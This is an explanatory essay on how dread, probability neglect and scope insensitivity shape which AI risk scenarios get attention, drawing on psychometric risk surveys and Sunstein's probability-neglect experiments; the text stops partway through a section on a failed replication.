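# How dread and probability neglect shape which AI risk scenarios get attention

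## Risk, dread and what would count as distorted attention

Dread leads people to fear some hazards far more than others that would do equal harm on average. Probability neglect occurs when strong feeling about an outcome makes people less sensitive to how likely it is. Researchers have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly to nuclear power, pesticides, air travel and terrorism. Artificial intelligence is a newer case and harder to assess. The harms people expect from it range from biased hiring programs to human extinction, and the worst of them have never happened, so nobody can check the fear against a count of past victims. Whether dread and probability neglect distort the attention AI risks get therefore depends partly on facts and partly on what undistorted attention would look like.

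### Risk and the reactions to it

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk this way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. Analysts usually multiply them to get the expected harm, which is the average toll if the same gamble were repeated many times. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) pointed out that this assumes society should not care whether it faces a likely small harm or an unlikely large one, as long as the two products match. Most people do care, and they also want to know whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could turn into a catastrophe.

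Dread combines several of these concerns. People dread a hazard when it feels frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them against their will. Unknown risk is a separate quality, which a hazard has when it is new, unobservable, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed. Affect is the quick good or bad feeling that something evokes, such as the feeling many people get from the word "radiation" before they have thought about doses.

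Probability neglect means responding to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who named it, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that intense emotion fixes people's minds on the bad outcome itself. He thought that large differences in probability often still change what people do, but by much less than standard theory predicts when emotions run high. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be cautious, but if they would pay the same $100 when the chance is 1 in 100,000, they are more or less ignoring the probability.

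Just as probability neglect means giving too little weight to how likely a harm is, scope insensitivity means responding with little regard to how many are affected. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, respondents said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. When the victims are human, psychologists call this blunted feeling for large numbers psychic numbing.

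Availability, finally, means judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (2013, first printed decades earlier) described it in *Availability* as a reasonable shortcut, since common events are usually easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. It misleads when the ease of recalling an event doesn't match how often it happens. Sunstein recounts that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines steadily as the memory fades. He expected governments to err in the same way, controlling small risks too much when they come readily to mind and large risks too little when they do not.

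### Two hazards

Suppose hazard A has a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and hazard B has a 10% chance of killing 20 million.

| What a person compares | Hazard A | Hazard B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths (probability times toll) | 1 million | 2 million | B, by a factor of 2 |
| Toll alone, ignoring probability | 100 million | 20 million | A, by a factor of 5 |
| Probability alone, ignoring scope | 1% | 10% | B, by a factor of 10 |

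Ignoring probability reverses the ranking. Ignoring scope leaves B first in this case, but makes it seem ten times as serious as A rather than twice as serious. If A threatened 300 million people, its expected deaths would be 3 million and it should rank first, but someone who treats any mass death as simply "a catastrophe" would still put B first.

Few people ignore probability or deaths completely. Suppose a person's concern is proportional to p^a × N^b, where p is the probability, N is the number of deaths, and the exponents a and b run from 0 (no sensitivity) to 1 (full sensitivity). Concern about A divided by concern about B is then 0.1^a × 5^b. With both exponents at 1, this gives 0.5, the correct ratio. If b stays at 1, a moderate loss of sensitivity to probability, with a below about 0.7, is enough to make A the greater concern. But if both exponents fall to 0.5, the ratio is about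 0.71 and B remains the greater concern, because insensitivity to probability favours A, insensitivity to deaths favours B, and the two effects partly cancel.

This is a toy formula, but it shows why readers of AI risk surveys can't tell from people's rankings alone how they reasoned. Someone can reach the right ranking by making two mistakes that offset each other, and a wrong ranking may come from neglecting probability or from using it properly with a different starting estimate.

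### The AI scenarios

Four kinds of scenario cover most of the range of debate about AI and attention. They differ in size and in how much evidence supports them.

Present harms include discriminatory decisions by AI systems and the loss of jobs to automation. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with expert nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. They found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and reported that economists disagree about the size of the eventual effect. The 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition does not. They narrowed it to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would consider the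 broader concerns. A prominent document can therefore omit a harm because other bodies are expected to cover it, even if nobody has decided that it matters less.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, from scams and cyberattacks to help with biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses OECD incident data through August 2026, describes many misuse incidents and rapid growth in their number, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks. That growth may partly reflect better reporting rather than more harm. The data also cover less severe misuse much better than the most severe kinds, and analysts can learn very little about the chance of an engineered pandemic from even a large number of documented frauds.

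Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Such scenarios need not kill everyone, but the version that matters most for comparisons of dread ends in human extinction. That makes it an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from a group whose main purpose was to reduce such risks, compares risks by how many beings they would affect and how bad the outcome would be for each. Extinction scores high on both because it would remove everything of value for all future generations. An s-risk scores even higher because it would add vast amounts of something bad, possibly to artificial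 minds. It could result from accident or conflict as well as malice.

These risk categories overlap. A stolen model could lead first to misuse and then to loss of control, and a system beyond control could cause extinction or an s-risk. The evidence is weaker for the later steps, though. Bengio and colleagues say that there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

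### Attention, believed probability and priority

People mix up three things when they talk about which AI risks are "taken seriously". Attention is what people mention, worry about, report on or fund. Believed probability is the chance they would give if asked for a number. Priority is what they would put first if they had to divide a limited budget. A newspaper reader can, without contradiction, worry every evening about extinction, think it very unlikely and want the government to spend its money on fighting fraud.

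Measures of attention and of believed harm can differ. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise. The 272 AI experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. Each also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity.

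That gap may or may not be a bias. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or that the experts were weighing something the severity scale failed to capture. A simpler problem is that the two lists come from different raters, since experts judged severity only within their own areas, while everyone chose top concerns from the full set.

Dread can also be unrelated to mortality. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a classic set of people's ratings of a range of hazards. They found that perceived risk correlated with expected deaths, but dread did not. A poll that asks "how worried are you?" may therefore measure something that is not closely related to what its readers think it shows.

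Priority also depends on how far action can reduce a risk, which neither worry nor probability reflects. Take hazards A and B again, and suppose the same sum of money would cut A's probability from 1% to 0.5%, or B's from 10% to 9%. Spending it on A would avert 500,000 expected deaths, and spending it on B would avert 200,000. The money is better spent on A, even though B is the larger risk. The Foundational Research Institute makes the same point about s-risks, its own cause. Even if one should prevent the worst risks and s-risks are the worst, it does not follow that one should work on s-risks, because their probability, the chance of doing anything about them and the amount of work already under way also matter.

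### What attention should match

Distortion is a gap between the attention a risk gets and the attention it would get under some stated standard. For road accidents, anyone can count deaths and headlines, and most people will accept that a cause of death with ten times as many victims should get more attention. AI-caused extinction has never happened, so there are no deaths to count. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement among their experts about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), dangerous capabilities and the welfare of AI systems, where there are no historical frequencies to anchor an estimate. Someone who says that the public worries "too much" or "too little" about extinction has already assumed a probability, or a rule for judging the risk without one.

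Sunstein's account of probability neglect applies to risks to which people can attach a probability. Where they cannot, Sunstein allows that they might do well to focus on the worst case and follow the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If AI extinction is such a risk, attending to how bad it would be without asking how likely it is may not be an error. But this exception is hard to limit. Once s-risks are included, the worst case is always an s-risk, and under maximin even the remotest possibility of one would decide every choice that bears on it. Most people would want at least a rough probability before accepting that, which brings back the need for a standard.

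**Expected harm** is the obvious candidate. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to allocate effort in proportion. By this measure, attention is distorted if A gets more of it than B. But the standard takes probabilities as given, and for loss of control they are most of what is in dispute. It also needs a common unit of harm, which the Delphi study shows is hard to build. The study's top severity level began at about 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it would include hazard A, hazard B and human extinction alike, and the scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves. Expected harm also leaves out how much action can help, as well as consent and control, which Kasperson and colleagues found that people care about, though it is disputed whether they are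 mistaken to do so.

**Calibrated forecasts** could supply the missing probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and a superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. Attention would count as distorted if it departed from what superforecasters' probabilities support. But accuracy on elections and oil prices may not carry over to human extinction, and small probabilities are very hard to check. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so even a hundred comparable cases would barely test the forecast, and there are no comparable cases for extinction. Specialists may know more, but their accuracy has usually not been measured. Saeri and colleagues concede this about their panel, but argue that generalist forecasters lack the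 knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. A probability is also not enough to judge how bad an outcome would be or what anyone can do about it.

Using **a person's own judgement after reflection** as the standard avoids imposing an outside number. Sunstein describes people who refuse to travel to a country they would enjoy, although they believe on reflection that their fear is not entirely rational. By their own judgement, their attention is distorted. This standard can include consent, fairness and how much acting would help, if the person cares about them. But reflection may not correct a false belief. Someone who thinks an event is likely because films have made it vivid may still think so after reflecting, and two careful people may reach very different judgements. The result may also depend on how the judgement is elicited, including what the person reads beforehand, which questions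 come first and whether anyone asks her for a number.

The standards can disagree about a single case. A woman who has thought hard about hazards A and B may still give A more of her attention because she regards a death toll of 100 million as more than ten times as bad as one of 20 million, which outweighs B's tenfold higher probability. Her attention counts as distorted if the standard is expected deaths, but not if it is her own reflective judgement. A forecaster can comment only on the probabilities, 1% for A and 10% for B.

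Dread probably often draws attention to a hazard, but it can also reduce attention, because people avoid frightening things. Sunstein notes that some people refuse to fly partly to spare themselves the anxiety of flying. The same motive could lead someone to skip an article about extinction or stop a conversation about extreme suffering. Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may treat some real risks as if they did not exist. The Foundational Research Institute judged in 2017 that s-risks got much less attention than extinction, and less than they warranted. Avoidance would explain that, but so would availability, since nobody can recall an example of an s-risk, or a considered belief that such outcomes are very improbable. Researchers who find little worry about a scenario in a survey cannot separate these explanations unless they also ask respondents how likely they think the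 scenario is and whether they would rather not think about it.

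## Rating surveys of what makes a hazard dreaded, and where AI falls

Most evidence about dread comes from surveys that use the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers statistically reduce the ratings to a few dimensions. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the method in 1978 to explain why people react so differently to different technologies. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

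### From ratings to a map

Fischhoff and colleagues chose 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Some participants judged risk, giving 10 to the item with the least risk of death, 20 to an item twice as risky, and so on. Others judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk is and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

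Averaging the ratings across participants gives each item nine numbers, one for each scale. Many of the scales are correlated. For instance, risks rated as new also tend to be rated as not understood by the people exposed to them. Factor analysis uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much of the variation between items as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each sum is a factor, and a scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, from −1 to 1. The average of the nine squared loadings is the share of the variation that the factor accounts for. An item's scores on the two factors are its coordinates on a map.

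Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same items and scales. In 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market and kept the 75 who appeared to have read the instructions. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had changed little since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation. The table gives the loadings from both years, with signs reversed where necessary so that a positive number always means more of the quality named.

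| Quality of the risk | Unknown factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed in effect | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.31 |
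| Kills many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Share of variation | 59% | 47% | 21% | 37% |

The dread factor's share grew from 21% in 1978 to 37% in 2013, and its content changed. In 1978 it consisted mainly of fatality, and Fischhoff's group called it "severity". The gut-level dread scale loaded slightly more on the other factor that year. By 2013 the dread factor also included lack of control and involuntary exposure, as it had in some of Slovic's later studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that 24-hour news may have strengthened dread, but they stress that both samples were so small that they allow only a rough comparison.

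Dread accounted for a larger share of the variation, but the two factors had about equally strong effects, in opposite directions, on how risky people thought an item was. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the factors to predict average risk ratings, they explained 60% of the variation in those ratings. Items higher on dread seemed riskier, while items higher on unknown risk seemed less risky, because participants gave some of their highest risk ratings to well-understood hazards such as handguns and smoking. A hazard can also become familiar without becoming less frightening. Nuclear power was an outlier on unknown risk in 1978 and only tenth of the 30 items in 2013, yet people still rated it the most dreaded.

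### Where AI falls

The Basel Risk Norms, the largest set of such ratings when it appeared, include AI among 1,004 sources of risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had 1,506 people rate how risky or safe the sources were and another 2,360 rate them on the nine qualities. The dominant dimension resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The scales for newness and for how well exposed people know the risk were related to this dimension at least as strongly as to the next one, so the classic unknown dimension was no longer distinct with this long and varied list. The analysis focuses on how ratings relate to each other across the whole list rather than on how AI ranks. Data collection ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched, so the ratings of AI date from before most people had used a chatbot.

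*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) places AI more directly. The researchers surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. For each of seven digital hazards, the workers rated overall riskiness and then nine qualities. The researchers averaged five of the quality ratings into a dread score and the other four into an unknown-risk score. All scores run from 1 to 7.

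| Hazard | Overall riskiness | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI scored almost a full point higher on unknown risk than any other hazard, but its dread score was middling. Carbone and colleagues put AI in the high-dread, high-unknown quarter of their map. Its dread score of 4.39 is above the scale's midpoint of 4, but so are the scores of five other hazards on the list. AI's overall riskiness rating was the second lowest. As in the American data, people did not rate an unfamiliar hazard as very risky.

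The survey's wording probably explains part of this. Carbone and colleagues described malware to the workers as something that can damage a computer system, and phishing as a trick by criminals. They described generative AI as technology that creates text, images or video, such as ChatGPT. The workers were therefore comparing attacks with a tool that many of them had chosen to use. The three items that named ordinary tools or activities got the three lowest riskiness scores. A worker who had pictured an AI system beyond anyone's control would surely have answered the questions about control and fatality differently. The survey is therefore good evidence of how people see chatbots, but we can learn very little from it about their views on extinction.

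### Whether "AI" is one hazard

Surveys that ask about specific AI uses and risks find that people distinguish between them. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that AI applications fell into six clusters when people rated their social risk and social value. In Japan, Tanibe's (2026) survey of how the public perceives the risks of AI, *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, found relatively weak concern about companies using people's data to train AI, though this varied with the kind of data, such as social media posts or purchase histories. People who pictured AI as following rules worried more about unexpected risks. Respondents in a University of Zurich study worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophes.

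How researchers describe a risk may also affect how people rate it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) had participants rate their concern about 12 named risk domains, then rate ten realistic applications whose risks the questionnaire left unnamed. The study used this design because earlier research had shown that people judge concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions. An item labeled only "AI" is highly abstract, and each respondent has to decide what it refers to.

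A survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, seems to point the other way. Its respondents rated 16 concerns about AI, and a factor analysis found one strongly dominant factor, as if they had a single general worry about AI. But the analysis compares people rather than applications, and someone's general level of concern can affect all of their answers while the scenarios still differ a lot. Suppose three people rate their worry about biased hiring at 3, 5 and 7, and their worry about extinction at 1, 3 and 5. The two worries correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find a single factor, even though all three people worry more about hiring.

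According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, participants in a scenario survey rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it seemed to them personally, how useful it would be and whether they saw it as positive or negative. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), overall value ratings followed perceived risk and benefit and had little to do with expected likelihood. This doesn't by itself show probability neglect, because people can reasonably call an outcome terrible while thinking it will never happen. Neglect would show up if likelihood also made no difference to how much people wanted to spend on preventing the outcome.

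These surveys measured concern, perceived risk or value rather than the nine psychometric qualities, so placing each AI scenario on the dread map is partly guesswork. Extinction through loss of control should land near the extreme on both dimensions, since it would be fatal to everyone, involuntary, uncontrollable, new and poorly understood. The risk from a biased hiring program is involuntary and hard for an applicant to control, but it doesn't kill anyone. S-risks fit the scales badly because the classic questions cover how many people a risk kills at once and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. An outcome in which vast numbers of beings suffer but stay alive could therefore score low on severity.

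### What averages hide

In the Basel data, the nine qualities explained 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness ratings. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that figures like this describe averages, and that the same qualities explain far less of the differences between individuals' judgements.

Suppose that hazards differ in average dread with a variance of 1, and that each person's risk rating equals a hazard's average dread plus personal scatter with a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in single ratings. If researchers average 100 people's ratings of each hazard, the variance of the scatter falls to 4/100, and dread explains 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variation in the averages, even though the individual ratings are the same.

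Carbone and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting correlations across individual workers. Workers who gave AI a higher dread score also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, so dread explained about 22% of the variation in perceived risk. Unknown risk had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05). The Italian and Basel studies used different hazards and questions, so the gap between 22% and 81.8% can't be used to measure the averaging effect, though it is in the direction Sjöberg described. Workers also differed in how much they dreaded AI, which the average score doesn't show. When Carbone and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their ratings, one group, a quarter of the sample, gave AI an average dread score of 4.95, while two groups that together made up 62% of the sample averaged about 4.1.

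The dimensions depend on what people rate. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 items relevant to ecological risk on 30 scales, and found five factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine standard measures to the American public's views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But in two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

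Control and consent are the least settled part of the scheme. In 1978 they belonged with unknown risk, in 2013 mostly with dread, and in the health study sometimes with neither. This matters for AI because a dread score usually mixes them with fear. Carbone and colleagues counted both as part of dread and found that the two-factor structure fit acceptably, but a score of 4.39 could still come from workers who find AI terrifying or from workers who are calm about it but feel they had no say.

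### Mistake or value

Lay people and experts disagree sharply about some hazards. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues compared three lay groups with experts on the original 30 items. They found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of these. The experts' risk ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while the experts placed it much lower.

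Slovic thinks lay people often have good reasons for this. In *Perception of risk* (1987) he argued that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about hazards. He holds that lay people's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out, such as whether a risk is fair and whether people consented to it and can control it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan similarly thinks fear is partly a way of perceiving what a risk means for the things a person values, so disputes about risk are often disputes about how society should be.

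In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) accepts that such qualities matter to people but thinks that simple errors of fact explain much of the disagreement. He points out that the researchers chose the qualities that participants rated. People who fear something tend to rate it badly on any list of bad qualities, and they may fear it only because they think it kills a lot of people. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th. Beliefs about death tolls can explain that gap, which differences in consent or fairness can hardly account for. Slovic's own studies also found that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma.

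*Rating the Risks* contains evidence against the idea that people rate a hazard badly simply because they fear it. The experts' average ratings on the nine qualities were much like those of lay people, even though the experts thought nuclear power far less risky than lay people did. If dread ratings merely reflected a belief that a hazard is large, the experts should have given nuclear power a low one. This evidence is limited, though, because the dread scale was about whether *people* dread a risk, so experts could have been reporting other people's dread rather than their own.

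The same study also gives Sunstein some support. Ratings of dread and lethality predicted the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly, but only when combined with their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main technical study of reactor safety put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and the odds against it in the coming year at about 2,000,000 to 1. Some of the gap may come from later deaths, such as those from cancer, which the 3,300 excludes. Respondents' answers also don't show how likely they thought a disastrous year was.

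Sunstein offers another explanation, from the political scientist Howard Margolis, that people may be looking at a hazard's dangers and overlooking its benefits. Parents in New York, for example, demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, but many changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. Sunstein also cites Slovic's finding that people rarely see a product as both very risky and very beneficial. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this inverse relation as consistent across many technologies, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relation across their 30 items.

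The two sides are closer on principle than their rhetoric suggests. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, that involve special suffering or that fall mainly on children, and he wants policy to include values that people still hold after reflection. But he doubts that such values explain most of the survey results.

### Risks from AI that people did not choose

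Sunstein's argument depends on experts having better numbers than the public. They do for tornadoes and strokes, and to some extent for AI-assisted fraud. If people worry about an AI harm because they overestimate how common it is, accurate figures should calm them. No such figures exist for extinction. The Italian workers found AI strange but rated it less risky than phishing, so their ratings show no excess fear that error could explain.

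The value reading holds only if AI risks are involuntary in a sense that matters, and "voluntary" is ambiguous. Sunstein proposes replacing it with two questions, whether people know about the risk and how much they must give up to avoid it. By this test, using a chatbot at home is about as voluntary as riding a bicycle. A job applicant, however, may not know that a program is screening applications, and can avoid it only by giving up the job. No one can avoid the risk of loss of control, because someone who never touches a computer is as exposed as the engineers who build the system. So even by Sunstein's stricter standard, lack of consent is a good reason for extra concern about the largest AI risks, but a poor one in the case of ordinary use.

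Sunstein mentions that in an analysis of arsenic in drinking water, the US Environmental Protection Agency raised the monetary value of the risk by 7% because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable. An increase of that size could decide between two AI risks with about the same expected harm, but it could not rank a very improbable scenario above one with a hundred times its expected harm. People who agree with Slovic may well think 7% is far too low. Rating surveys can't settle how much extra weight involuntary risks should get, because ratings on a seven-point scale don't measure how much people value consent relative to lives.

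Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people rated more involuntary hazards as more beneficial. Each extra point on the involuntariness scale went with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit; electric power, rated the most beneficial, scored 86. They suggest that societies tend to impose useful technologies. People might come to see AI as imposed but beneficial too, provided they think its benefits reach those who bear the risk. This would fit Slovic's view, because fairness would partly explain their judgment, but it would also fit Margolis's, because they would have noticed the benefits.

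People may also treat the lack of consent as evidence of danger, which doesn't fully fit either side. A company that gains from a technology but bears only a small part of the possible harm has less reason to be careful, so someone who knows nothing else about an imposed risk might sensibly raise their estimate of its probability. Consent would then affect worry by changing how likely people think the harm is, and they might be right.

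A survey could separate these explanations by asking each person how likely an AI outcome is, how many people it would harm and whether those people had any choice. If answers about choice still predicted worry among people who gave the same estimates of likelihood and harm, values would be part of the explanation. Beliefs about facts would be enough if those answers predicted only the estimates. Carbone and colleagues asked about voluntariness but not likelihood, so either explanation could account for the dread of AI among the workers they surveyed.

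## Laboratory experiments on whether strong feeling hides probability

Sunstein claims that intense emotion makes people neglect probability. Researchers can test this in an experiment by giving different people different probabilities for the same harm and seeing whether their answers change.

The test is complicated because even calm people handle small probabilities badly. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay about the same insurance premium, on average, for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one risk, and it is hard to judge whether 1 in 100,000 is high without another risk to compare it with. But the problem remains even when people can compare. In another study, people offered only 20% more for a reduction in the risk of serious injury that was three times as large. To show that emotion makes a difference, an experiment has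 to vary both the strength of feeling and the probability, and find that probability matters less when feeling is strong.

### Kisses, shocks and arsenic

Sunstein relied most on the experiments in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. In the group told to imagine that they would definitely get what they chose, 35% preferred the kiss. In the group told to imagine only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Under standard theory, the two groups should answer alike, because cutting both chances from 100% to 1% doesn't change which option a person prefers. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that the kiss evokes more feeling than the money, so it loses less of its appeal when it becomes unlikely.

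In another of their experiments, participants imagined a study that carried some chance of either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold, from $1 to $18, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half, from $7 to $10.

Sunstein then ran his own experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He randomly assigned them to four groups and asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. Two groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the other two read a vivid description of a gruesome and intensely painful disease. Students ticked one of seven amounts from $0 to "$800 or more". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected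 Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reported a repeat of the experiment at Harvard Law School, with groups as small as 13.

| Description and place | Mean (median) at 1 in 1 million | Mean (median) at 1 in 100,000 | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Chicago | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Vivid, Chicago | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Plain, Harvard | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
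| Vivid, Harvard | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Sunstein and Zeckhauser wrote that payments for the vividly described cancer did not vary despite the tenfold difference in risk. That fits the Harvard means fairly well, but at Chicago only the median stayed the same, and Sunstein warned that the widely spaced payment options made medians unreliable. The Chicago mean rose by 81% in the vivid condition and by 173% in the plain one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increases were almost the same in dollars ($108 and $123), but proportions are the fairer measure, since a cancer that seems twice as bad should double the payment at both levels of risk. Even so, the Chicago results are only weak evidence for Sunstein's claim.

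These experiments are much better evidence that people respond too little to probability in general than that strong feeling makes them neglect it. A tenfold increase in risk should raise payments about tenfold, but it did not raise them much more than fourfold in any group.

Sunstein also cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which made people angry, with radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People responded to the nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million, but their response to radon depended on the size of the risk. Ignoring probability is less clearly an error when people are angry than when they are afraid, because they may resent having a risk imposed on them at all, whatever its size.

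### A flatter curve

Decision researchers describe these responses with a weighting function, which turns a stated probability p into the weight w(p) that it carries in a choice. One common form is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g measures sensitivity to probability. When g is 1, the weight equals the probability. As g falls, the curve flattens in the middle, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

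| Sensitivity | Weight of 1% | Weight of 10% | Weight of 90% | 10% weight divided by 1% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10 |
| g = 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0.782 | 4.4 |
| g = 0.4 | 0.111 | 0.186 | 0.447 | 1.7 |

Someone with g = 0.4 still prefers a 1% chance of harm to a 10% chance, but treats the 10% chance as less than twice as serious. This is partial probability neglect. With complete neglect, every probability between impossible and certain would carry the same weight, so the curve would be flat with a jump at each end. Rottenstreich and Hsee predicted partial neglect for outcomes that evoke strong feeling. They expected people to react more to a move away from impossibility or certainty, and less to changes in between.

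Partial neglect of probability can reverse the order of the earlier hazards A (a 1% chance of killing 100 million people) and B (a 10% chance of killing 20 million), even though B has twice the expected deaths. With g = 0.7, the weighted tolls are 3.8 million for A and 3.4 million for B, so A looks slightly more serious. With g = 0.4, they are 11.1 million and 3.7 million, so A looks three times as serious.

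The payments to avoid a shock or a penalty give a rough estimate of g. The formula's denominator is the same for 1% and 99%, so the ratio of the two weights is 99^g. If payments are proportional to weights, the 18-fold rise for the cash penalty implies a g of about 0.63, and the rise from $7 to $10 for the shock implies about 0.08. The formula is unreliable at 0.08, because its weights no longer rise steadily with probability when g is below about 0.28. Taken at face value, the shock result is close to complete neglect of probability.

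### The failed replication

The kiss experiment did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with large samples, gave 7,218 people the same choice. The kiss was slightly less popular when it was unlikely (47%) than when it was certain (51%), whereas Rottenstreich and Hsee had found it much more popular when it was unlikely. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations in the original study and −0.08 in the replication. The original study had only 40 participants, so its estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with almost no effect.

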